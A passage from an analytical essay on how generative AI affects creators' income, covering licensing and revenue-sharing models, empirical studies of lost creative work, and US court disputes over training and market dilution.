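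If the law makes the platform share AI revenue with the creators who supply training data, the weaker creator will stay on the platform even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of human-made pictures, and customers move to the generator, although it is no better or cheaper than before. With one set of values that meets the paper's conditions, when creators get no AI revenue, 100 of 1,000 customers buy from the weaker creator, 300 buy from the stronger one and 600 use the generator. With revenue sharing, the figures are 0, 50 and 950. The weaker creator's income still rises about eightfold and the stronger one's nearly threefold, but customers are worse off.

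These creators avoid the illustrators' problem because a share of revenue rises with the number of commissions the generator takes, while a flat $5,000 fee does not. The result also depends on there being only two creators, since losing either one's data noticeably weakens the generator. A platform with 1,000 similar photographers would not need to keep them all, and those it dropped would have no share of revenue to make up for lost sales. Opting out alone doesn't help in the model either, because the creator gives up her share of AI revenue and wins back no customers.

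### Refusing alone, large catalogues and joint bargaining

People who defend signing often say that one refusal changes nothing, and they are right when the developer needs only 200 of the 1,000 illustrators. If one illustrator declines, another takes her place. Her refusal saves nobody's commissions and leaves her $4,000 worse off, whereas signing would have left her $1,000 better off, so it would be hard to blame her for signing. But if 801 illustrators refused together, the developer could not get its 200 licences.

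Joint refusal works only if the developer needs the group's work. It may be able to use pictures whose copyright has expired, or buy and scan printed books for text, which the judge in *Bartz* held to be fair use. If these are enough, the competition arrives whether or not anyone signs, so c is zero and the whole fee is a gain.

Owners of large catalogues can bargain alone, because a developer would notice if a whole archive were missing. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, put the number of content licensing deals at about 280 by April 2026 and cite reports that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million. According to Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, owners can also negotiate with developers of small models, but negotiation over large models is prohibitively difficult.

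A large owner may also take more of the damage into account. An agency that bore the losses of 300 of the illustrators would refuse $5,000 a licence, since each licence would cost it $6,000. But a stock library that owns its pictures outright, and has no stake in what illustrators earn next year, would take the money. Peukert (2025) sees a further problem with large deals, arguing in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that unless licences come on standard terms open to everyone, only the largest AI firms will be able to get the data, and both the AI and content industries will become more concentrated.

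If all 1,000 illustrators bargained together, they would count the full $20,000 of damage from each licence and refuse any lower fee. A developer who valued each licence at $6,000 would buy none, while one who valued it at $30,000 could offer a fee that left every illustrator better off.

But the group would have to stay united. The developer could offer any member $5,000 to license separately, and she would gain $4,980 by accepting, so members would probably have to give a common body the power to license their work. Sag expects such a body to fail. Nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output, so the body could not pay by use, and he thinks the large owners who already have deals would get nearly all the money. Even if he is right about how the money would be divided, the body might still be able to raise the price.

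Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Employees may generally bargain through a union, but American law treats self-employed illustrators as separate businesses. An agreement among them to set a minimum fee is normally illegal price-fixing, and an agreement to refuse licences can be an illegal boycott. The European Union also restricts such agreements between businesses. Farboodi and colleagues think a joint body for AI licensing would probably need a statutory exemption, like those the U.S. Copyright Act already provides for several kinds of collective licensing.

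These laws exist partly to protect customers, who take no part in the negotiation. Bargaining jointly, the illustrators would turn down $15,000 a licence even if users of the generator stood to gain far more than the illustrators lost. A legislature that allowed joint bargaining would have to decide how much of the public's gain the illustrators may block, and would need some idea of how much work they stand to lose.

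## How much paid creative work has been lost, and would licensing have saved it?

Nobody has added up all the paid creative work that generative AI has displaced. Researchers have mostly studied single platforms, counting sales, uploads or job posts before and after AI tools arrived. They have found substantial losses in stock images and routine writing, but a study of American artists' earnings found little change up to 2023.

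Licensing might not have prevented these losses, because a customer choosing between an illustrator and an image generator may not care how the developer obtained its training data.

### Stock images

The best evidence on sales comes from a stock-image platform, where businesses and journalists pay a monthly subscription to use photographs and illustrations. In December 2022 the platform announced that contributors could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. It kept AI images out of some markets because of legal concerns about pictures containing brand names.

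*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared markets where an image platform allowed AI images with markets where it banned them. If sales of non-AI images fell further in the markets that allowed AI, the difference is an estimate of AI's effect. Every image on the platform has the same price, so neither kind could undercut the other.

The newest estimates come from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026). Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent, and the number of artists making them fell by 29 per cent, while total sales rose by 82 per cent. In a market that would otherwise have sold 1,000 images, buyers therefore bought about 720 images made without AI and 1,100 made with it. Most of the AI sales were additional, so counting every AI image as a sale taken from an artist would overstate the loss.

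These estimates are not very stable. In the 2025 draft, the estimated rise in total sales was 39 per cent and the estimated loss of artists was 23 per cent. Artists who work without AI also moved into niches in response, and if some of them moved into the markets that banned AI, the comparison exaggerates the loss. The count of artists who left may also include some who switched completely to AI.

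The damage varied between markets. Goldberg and Lam found that AI images almost took over production in some small markets. Artists working without AI fared better with pictures of people, perhaps because sellers need a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to arrange for a generated face.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. The NovelAI image generator, launched on 3 October 2022, was unusually good at this style. By November, AI had produced about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. Comic artists could therefore serve as a comparison group for illustrators.

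After the launch, illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1 per cent less work relative to comic artists. Illustrators who linked to a commercial site, for example to sell subscriptions, uploaded 14.3 per cent less. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often. The drop was steeper among illustrators who mainly drew characters that AI users often depicted. This suggests that competition, and not just general pessimism about AI, contributed to the drop.

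Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established creators took up AI, so switching to AI can explain few of the missing uploads. The drop in uploads does not measure lost income, however, because some illustrators may have posted less and sold as much, while others may have posted as usual and lost paying subscribers. Comic artists are also an imperfect comparison group, since they faced some AI competition too, and later generators have become better at keeping characters consistent.

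### Books

Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The underlying research uses a sample of 333,000 books, and a second set of 479,000 for following writers' careers. It uses the number of reader ratings as a proxy for sales.

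Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text and that readers used these books less. Writers who were already publishing before language models spread have released more books, and their output of books without AI has held steady. Readers have gained a little from the extra choice. The estimated gain is smaller than in their earlier January draft, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), which put it at a quarter to a half in the long run.

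Income can fall even when output holds steady. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 novels through an AI detector and matched them to daily Amazon sales. The novels came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and nearly all were self-published. Books with more than 25 per cent AI text made up a fifth of the sample. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

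The study's most striking figures are its least reliable evidence of harm. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample contains no books from before 2023, so it starts almost empty and the average age of its books rises over time. Most books sell best when they are new, so revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

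A better comparison covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On this measure, 2025 releases with no AI text earned less on average than those from 2023 in seven of eight genres. In fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre that AI text reached latest and least, they earned 35 per cent more. This is the pattern one would expect if AI books were taking sales, but it could have other causes, such as more competition between human authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational.

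The two book studies are compatible, because a novelist can write as many books as before and earn less from each.

### Freelance writing, design and translation

The first evidence of lost work came from freelance websites. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for easily automated writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work, and posts for image-making fell by 17 per cent. It also reports that Hui and colleagues found that image generators reduced the earnings of even high-quality freelancers in artistic jobs.

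A fall in job posts does not mean an equal fall in income. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, reports that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing services exposed to AI had 2 per cent fewer jobs per month and earned 5 per cent less. Translators also completed fewer tasks and earned less, while web developers completed more and earned more.

The newest figures come from two companies with an interest in the result, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared how people use ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing, such as blog articles and product descriptions, fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Their share then fell from 1.84 to 1.27 per cent in one year. Art and illustration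 lost about a ninth of its share in that year, while video and animation grew to almost 10 per cent of all posts.

In 43 of the 63 categories compared, heavy ChatGPT use coincided with a loss of share or light use with a gain. Clients also offered about 52 per cent more for fixed-price jobs involving AI than for other jobs in the same category and month. These findings are descriptive, and Chin and colleagues measure posts and advertised budgets, not freelancers' earnings. A category can also gain share while losing jobs if the whole market is shrinking.

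Some freelancers use AI and lose work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI, sixteen said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and thirteen were in both groups. One designer said a logo that once took three to five days now takes at most fifteen minutes. Thirty interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest why a freelancer's output can rise while her income does not. If every designer works faster, clients may expect to pay less.

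### What surveys and earnings data show

In a University of Cambridge survey, 39 per cent of published British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to in future. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work as novelists entirely. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* explains that some of the lost income came from other jobs that support novel writing. The sample was 258 authors and 74 people in the industry, according to The Bookseller.

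The survey counts the novelists who report a loss but doesn't measure how much they lost. Writers who are worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. A novelist who loses a regular copywriting client can often find out why, but she can only guess why a book sold 500 fewer copies.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* uses the American Community Survey, a government survey, to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models. Through 2023, it finds little sign of lower earnings in the more exposed occupations, and in some calculations those occupations did slightly better. Employment grew more slowly in some of them in 2023.

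That finding weighs against claims of an immediate collapse in artists' incomes, but it covers only the first full year after ChatGPT's release, when image and text generators were much weaker. Annual averages can also hide losses among people who leave an occupation, whose earnings no longer count towards them. If a low-earning photographer takes an office job, the average for photographers may even rise.

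### Generators built from licensed or free works

The best test of whether licensing saves paid creative work would compare two similar markets, one with only licensed generators and one with only unlicensed ones. No such comparison exists because customers can use both kinds. But several developers have built generators from works they had licensed or that anyone may use.

In 2023, Adobe launched Firefly, an image generator trained on Adobe's stock-image library, openly licensed works and works whose copyright had expired. Contributors to the library could not opt out, because Adobe treated their existing contracts as permission. It paid them a bonus based on how many images they had supplied and how often customers had licensed those images, but did not publish the amounts. About 5 per cent of the training images were AI-generated, and some of these came from generators whose developers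 had no comparable licences. By April 2025, customers had made more than 22 billion images and other files with Firefly.

In July 2025, Moonvalley released Marey, a video generator for film-makers that it says was trained only on licensed footage. Earlier that year, Moonvalley and other developers paid creators roughly $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished video. At those rates, ten hours of footage would have earned a creator about $600 to $2,400.

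In August 2025 ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, released a music generator after signing agreements with the music publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. The companies did not publish the fees. Spotify plans a tool for making AI covers and remixes, and Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports that Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for it.

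For text, the nearest equivalent is the Common Pile, a collection of about eight terabytes of writing and code that is openly licensed or out of copyright. A group led by the non-profit EleutherAI published it in June 2025, along with two language models trained on it, and the people who wrote the text received nothing. The models performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023 and were far behind the best commercial models of mid-2025.

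Developers can therefore sell image, video and music generators without relying on unlicensed works. It is less certain that they could do the same with text generators, since no leading developer has released a top language model trained only on licensed or free-to-use writing. A strict licensing rule might have kept language models weaker for some years.

### Fifty cents a picture

Derek Slater, a policy consultant who spent 15 years in Google's public policy team, argues that licensing is the wrong tool for protecting jobs. In *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025), he notes that many rights holders believe developers can build good models from licensed data. If they are right, a company that wants to save money will use one of those models instead of an illustrator. Rights holders would be paid for the training, but the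 company would still have the same reason to stop hiring.

The company training the model may itself be the rights holder. A record label that owns a large catalogue can train a music generator on it and then pay fewer musicians.

Slater also doubts that licence fees would make up for lost work. Stability AI, an early backer of Stable Diffusion, was worth about $1 billion when the generator became popular. Even if artists had received the company's entire value, they would have got a one-time payment of about 50 cents for each of the two billion training images. An illustrator with 400 pictures in the collection would have received $200. She would have needed 20,000 pictures to replace $10,000 in commissions lost in a single year.

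The 50-cent figure depends heavily on the company's value. A developer worth 100 times as much could in theory pay $50 an image, or $20,000 to the same illustrator. But no developer will pay out its entire value, and large agencies and platforms would take part of whatever it did pay. Slater's arithmetic is better evidence of how little one early company could have paid than of a limit for the whole industry.

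His argument about hiring does not depend on the size of the fee. On the platform Goldberg and Lam studied, buyers could see which images were AI-generated and paid the same price for either kind, yet they bought AI images in large numbers. Licensing could even speed up this shift, because some businesses avoid image generators for fear of being sued, and Adobe sells Firefly to them as safe for commercial use.

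### What licensing could still change

The best reply to Slater is that a licensing rule matters most before a generator reaches the market, when it could raise the developer's costs, delay the product or limit what the product does.

Licensing would protect few commissions by making AI pictures more expensive. Suppose an illustrator charges $200 for a picture and an AI developer charges 4 cents. If royalties doubled the developer's price, its picture would still cost only 8 cents. A fixed fee paid before training might not change the price, because the fee does not depend on how many pictures customers make. Royalties would matter more where human and AI work cost nearly the same, as in the cheapest stock images.

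The delay caused by licensing negotiations is worth more. If an illustrator stands to lose $15,000 a year to a generator, delaying it for two years while its developer negotiates over training data would save her $30,000 and give her time to find other work. The benefit disappears if customers can use a generator from a country that does not require licences, or if the largest developers can license a few big catalogues within months.

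The conditions of a licence could protect more paid creative work than the fee does. When Universal Music Group settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download the tracks they made, which keeps those tracks from competing with musicians on Spotify.

A single illustrator could rarely obtain such a condition, except from a developer whose product depends on her work in particular.

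### A model tuned on one author

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested how much one author's books contribute. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood.

The researchers had AI models do the same exercise in two ways. In one, they gave ordinary models a prompt containing 20 passages by the author, a description of the style and an outline of what to write. In the other, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

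Readers then compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which.

 

The trained writers judged the AI passage better written in roughly 27 per cent of comparisons when the models had only a prompt, and in 58 per cent after the models were fine-tuned. Among 516 college-educated readers recruited online, the share rose from about 57 to 70 per cent. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, though somebody would still have to shape that raw text into a novel. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

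Atwood's refusal could matter here, because a developer that wants to sell imitations of her writing cannot use another novelist's books instead. If the law required permission for fine-tuning, she could forbid the most convincing imitation or charge a high price for it. Without such a law she has little control, as the researchers could simply buy the e-books.

The human passages in the experiment were also imitations, so the results do not show that readers prefer AI imitations of Atwood to her own writing. A fine-tuned model competes more directly with ghostwriters and authors hired to continue someone else's series than with Atwood herself. General readers also liked the AI passages written from a prompt alone, and even if Atwood refused to license her work, a user could still paste 20 of her passages into a chatbot. Newer models may imitate her well without any fine-tuning.

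Readers might also choose differently if they knew which passage AI had written. In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred AI passages said the value of writing lay in its process and intention. Book buyers who agree may keep buying human-written books if they can identify them.

### A fixed pool of streaming money

AI tracks reduce streaming payments to human musicians even when they are a small share of plays. Suppose a service divides a fixed $1,000,000 according to plays, and listeners play human-made tracks 100 million times and AI tracks 10 million times. Human musicians and their labels then receive about $909,000, and a musician with a million plays gets $9,091 instead of the $10,000 they would get without the AI tracks.

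The loss is the same whether the AI developer licensed every song it trained on or none of them. If a licence gave rights holders a fifth of what the AI tracks earned, they would receive about $18,000 of the $91,000, but that money would go to the owners who signed the licence, not necessarily to the musicians who lost income.

So far, AI tracks make up a much larger share of music uploads than of plays. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by people trying to collect royalties, and it pays nothing for plays it identifies as fraud. If it excluded 85 per cent of AI plays,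 the rest would earn between about $1,500 and $4,600 of every $1,000,000 in royalties.

Other services may lose more to AI tracks, because Deezer leaves the ones it detects out of its recommendations. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a large collection costs musicians very little, but the finding shows that AI music reaches ordinary listeners. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

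Forecasts are much higher than these figures. Deezer cites a study for CISAC, the international body for authors' royalty societies. The study estimated that AI would put almost 25 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. That estimate covers more than streaming, and it measures revenue at risk, which may not all be lost.

Spotify warned in *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* that spam can "dilute the royalty pool". By October 2026, it had removed about 50 million tracks from its recommendations that year, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026). It still pays standard royalties when people genuinely listen to AI tracks. Tidal pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, even if the generator's developer licensed all its training music.

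## Is losing work to an AI competitor a wrong?

An illustrator who loses $15,000 a year because customers have switched to an image generator has been harmed, but not necessarily wronged. People constantly lose income to competitors, and usually nobody thinks the competitor has wronged them. If the generator's developer has wronged her, something must distinguish this competition from competition with a rival illustrator who works faster. American courts are now considering a legal claim of this kind, called market dilution.

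### Mill and the disappointed competitor

The best-known denial that losing out to a competitor is a wrong comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Competition is an awkward case for that principle because it harms the losers. Whoever gets ahead in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort. But Mill thought mankind does better overall when people pursue their aims despite such consequences. Society therefore gives the losers no legal or moral right to "immunity from this kind of suffering", he argued, and should intervene only against those who succeed by fraud, treachery or force.

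A writer could argue that taking her books from a pirate library belongs on Mill's list of forbidden means. But a developer that has licensed every book has used none of them. On Mill's view, a novelist who loses readers to that developer's model has no complaint against the developer, even if none of the licence money reached her.

Mill's argument depends on the claim that free competition benefits people in general, so it would not justify a kind of competition that left them worse off. It also leaves open whether the losers should get help, since a right to be protected from a loss is much stronger than a claim to support afterwards.

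### When a price effect wastes something

Many economists would add that the illustrator's loss is a price effect, which moves gains from sellers to buyers without wasting anything. Suppose she charges $200 for a picture that takes her a day, and could earn $120 a day at other work. If she cuts her price to $150 to keep a customer, the customer gains the $50 she loses. If the customer switches to an image generator that costs 4 cents a picture, and likes the result equally well, the customer gains almost $200 and the illustrator loses $80. Together they are about $120 better off, because she can spend the day on other work that pays $120.

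This reasoning assumes a market that works well. If the illustrator can find no other work, she loses $200, which cancels out the customer's gain.

It also assumes that people can insure themselves against bad luck. Suppose a thousand customers save $15 each when one illustrator loses $15,000. Before anyone knew whether image generators would work, she would gladly have bought insurance against them, and the customers could have sold it to her because they stood to gain if the generators worked. No such insurance exists, partly because an insurer could not easily tell an illustrator who had lost clients to AI from one who had stopped looking for them, and because all the claims would come at once. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that when markets are incomplete in this way, price effects generally do cause waste. Well-chosen taxes or subsidies could then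 make some people better off and nobody worse off.

Even a market with no waste can divide its gains unfairly. The standard calculation gives a dollar that a translator earning $20,000 loses the same weight as a dollar that a bank saves on brochures. It shows that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the losers remain worse off unless the winners actually compensate them.

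These failures are reasons for governments to act, but they don't prove that the developer wronged anyone. Calling a loss a price effect doesn't prove that the developer wronged nobody, either. A printer who sells unauthorised copies of a novel at half price hurts the author only by taking her sales. Copyright still forbids this, because fewer people could afford to write novels if printers were free to do it. Copyright therefore bans certain price effects, and the dispute over dilution is about whether the ban extends to new works that copy nothing from the old ones.

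### Two judges in one week

American courts decide whether copying is fair use by looking at its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Dilution concerns the last of these factors.

William Alsup, the judge whose ruling led to the *Bartz* settlement, rejected the idea on 23 June 2025. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. He had already compared Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*. The comparison with schoolchildren is an illustration, but his rejection of the authors' complaint was part of his reasoning for deciding that the training was fair use.

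Two days later Vince Chhabria (2025), a judge in the same court, called the comparison inapt in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, because a child who learns to write does not become a product that one person can use to generate countless competing books. He was ruling on a claim by thirteen authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models.

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. First, a model might reproduce the book, but neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books at issue. Second, training without permission might deprive authors of licence fees. He thought this argument circular, because a fee is owed only if permission was needed in the first place. He found the third, dilution, far more promising, because a reader who buys an AI-generated romance instead of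 a human-written one has bought a substitute, even if the two share no sentences. He expected gardening manuals and typical romances to suffer more than Agatha Christie's novels, whose readers want her books in particular.

Chhabria also rightly measured the harm from copying by comparing a model trained on copyrighted books with one trained without them. The second model would take some sales too, so an author can blame the copying only for the additional losses. If AI romances cost a novelist $2,000 a year, and a model trained only on books out of copyright would have cost her $1,500, the copying accounts for $500.

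The thirteen authors still lost. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and their evidence for it was a few pages from an expert describing AI books flooding Amazon. No evidence showed that Llama could write such books, or that anyone would buy them instead of the authors' own, such as the comedian Sarah Silverman's memoir. Meta's expert found no visible effect on the authors' sales soon after the release of Llama 3.

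Chhabria decided that these authors had failed to prove harm. His view that dilution will often defeat a fair use defence was dicta, meaning it did not affect the outcome. Neither judge's opinion binds any other court.

### The law since then

Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers and trained it on about 25,000 memos that drew on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a federal appeals court that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them.

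Ross's search engine answered questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Copyright owners can therefore cite the case as an example of a company that trained on protected text and lost even though its product showed users none of that text. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads the decision as a warning to generative AI defendants.

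But the court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and noted that Ross's system was not generative. Ross set out to replace one particular product, and some law firms did switch. That is very different from a million new novels crowding a genre. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Lawyers still expect other parties to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

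The most important of those cases is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 1 September the federal government took OpenAI's side on training. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training and output are separate uses of a work. It says that training can't replace a book because it shows nothing to the public, and that an output that resembles no particular book does no harm that copyright recognises. It dismisses Chhabria's discussion as dicta written without proper argument from the parties, and says that a similar view in the Copyright Office's 2025 report deserves no deference.

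The government relies heavily on a 2015 ruling about Google Books that binds Judge Stein. The appeal court accepted that a reader who finds a fact in Google's search results may not buy the book, but it thought such lost sales would usually involve material that copyright does not protect, such as facts. The Justice Department would treat genres the same way. Chhabria thought the Google case was different because Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, while a language model needs good writing to learn from.

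Sag agrees with the government about dilution but notes that Judge Stein is free to ignore its statement. He also thinks the statement separates training from output too sharply. If someone trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels and the model reliably produced close imitations, those imitations would be relevant to whether the training was fair.

OpenAI, Microsoft and their opponents asked the judge in September to settle the question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he admitted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Stiglitz is one of the outsiders supporting the copyright owners. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 29 briefs for the owners, 19 for the AI companies and 8 for neither side. At least 44 of the 56 discuss dilution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,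 a digital-rights group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep competing romances off the market if they copy nothing of hers. The Association of American Publishers replies that a flood of books built on its members' work threatens their revenue and visibility.

In October Judge Stein struck out part of the owners' evidence, a study suggesting that AI books displace human ones, after OpenAI accused its author of hiding a conflict of interest over funding. Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs* that the author denies the conflict, but that the owners did not oppose OpenAI's request. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because their evidence was weak.

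As of early November, Judge Stein had not set a date for oral argument. So far, no copyright owner appears to have won a case by arguing dilution.

### Who would collect after a win on dilution?

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) takes neither side but argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms of this kind. A good reason to agree is that a copyright claim concerns one owner, one work and one copier, while dilution comes from the whole training collection. A model would flood the market just as much if any one novel had been left out.

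This objection is weaker when a court is deciding whether a use is fair. To judge market harm, courts ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so they already count the combined effect of uses that each do negligible harm. Chhabria relied on this test. The poor fit becomes serious once a developer has lost and the court must decide who gets what.

Chhabria acknowledged that a developer that cannot rely on fair use generally has to pay the copyright owners for permission rather than stop. The payments therefore go to the owners of the copied works, who may not be the people harmed by competition from the AI.

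Suppose 3,000 people write romance novels, and a developer copies one novel by each of 1,000 of them. AI romances then cost each of the 3,000 writers $2,000 a year, or $6 million a year in total. If the developer loses in court and pays $3,000 for each book it copied, it makes a single payment of $3 million. A writer whose novel was copied recovers eighteen months of lost sales, or nine months if her publisher takes half. The other 2,000 writers lose $4 million a year between them and receive nothing, because the developer did not copy their books.

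Some of the money would go to people who have lost little. The proposed class of book owners in New York includes George R.R. Martin, and by Chhabria's reasoning, readers who want a Martin novel won't accept an AI substitute. Yet Martin could receive as much in statutory damages for each copied book as an unknown fantasy writer whose sales had collapsed. Judge Stein had not certified the class when Kang wrote on 20 November. Until he does, most authors whose books OpenAI copied are only potential claimants. The news companies are suing on their own behalf, not for a class.

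The performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the two Writers Guilds argue in a joint brief that unlicensed training harms "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as companies such as the news publishers (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). That is probably true, because when a newspaper or a studio loses revenue, it employs fewer reporters and actors.

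But the money would go to copyright owners, as with licences, and not necessarily to the workers who the unions say are harmed. The musicians' federation is already suing two record labels over AI licensing income that it says they kept. A newspaper with new licence income might keep a reporter it would otherwise have dismissed, or it might spend the money on dividends or on AI tools that replace the reporter.

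A win could still indirectly help people outside the case. Other copyright owners would find it easier to demand licences, and long negotiations could delay the next model. An order taking a model off the market would protect every competing writer, including those who own no copyrights, for as long as it lasted. But Chhabria expects such orders to be rare, and the Justice Department argues that any remedy should go no further than the plaintiffs need.

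### Built from the losers' own work

Whatever courts decide, people may think AI competition is unfair in a way that ordinary competition is not. The reason artists give most often is that the generator learned from their work. An image generator needs pictures to work, and it replaces the people who supplied them, whereas a loom did not need the weavers' old cloth. Chhabria makes a legal version of this point. Courts have let companies copy a rival's software to make compatible products, but he says those companies gained nothing from the creative expression in what they copied, while language models do benefit from it.

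The Justice Department responds with the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and later competed with him for readers. Nobody thinks she owed him money every time she published. The example doesn't fully answer Chhabria, because he said the law might tolerate a little competition, and one writer could not have ruined the market for Hemingway's work. But it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning from someone's work and then competing with them is wrong in itself.

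A better test is to hold the competition fixed and vary where the training data came from. Suppose two romance generators are equally good, but one developer copied living authors' novels without asking and the other used only books whose copyright had expired. Each generator costs one of the copied authors $2,000 a year in lost sales. If she thinks only the first developer wronged her, she is objecting to the unlicensed copying, since she lost the same amount to both. Her complaint is serious, but a licence agreed beforehand would answer it, and only people whose work the developer used can make it.

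The unions' brief quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved. This suggests that at least one person at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but foresight alone doesn't make competition a wrong. Anyone who opens a shop next to another shop can also foresee that the two will compete.

If a developer trained its AI on the work of people who then lose business to it, that use supports a claim to a share of the profits, which could be large if the work was indispensable. The claim is much stronger for an author whose books the developer used to build an imitation of her than for one novelist among hundreds of thousands in the training data.

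### The size of the flood

Chhabria's main reply to Alsup is that a model can produce millions of works with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into the originals. Schoolchildren take years to train, and they stop writing if they cannot earn a living from it, so the market limits how many writers there are. Almost the only limit on the number of AI novels is how many of them readers will tolerate.

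Scale makes the losses worse. A displaced worker in a slowly declining trade can retrain or retire, but thousands of illustrators who lose their clients in the same three years will compete for the same few alternatives.

It is harder to see how scale could turn something permissible into a wrong. Suppose a new competitor costs an illustrator $15 a year, and she agrees that she has no complaint. If a thousand such competitors cost her $15,000 between them, it is unclear which of them, if any, has wronged her. One answer is that a single AI developer is responsible for the whole $15,000, just as a factory may be liable for the smoke from all its chimneys even if the smoke from one would be trivial. But even one chimney's smoke is a small trespass on the neighbours' air, whereas the $15 loss involved no trespass, and permissible losses do not obviously add up to an impermissible one.

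Scale matters more to Mill's reason for allowing competition, which was that people in general gain from it. If a flood of AI-generated books led to fewer good books, that reason would no longer support allowing it. Chhabria has a similar concern and repeatedly returns to the incentive to create. The Justice Department agrees with him that copyright exists to benefit the public. It disputes only whether competition from works that copy nothing is a harm copyright should prevent.

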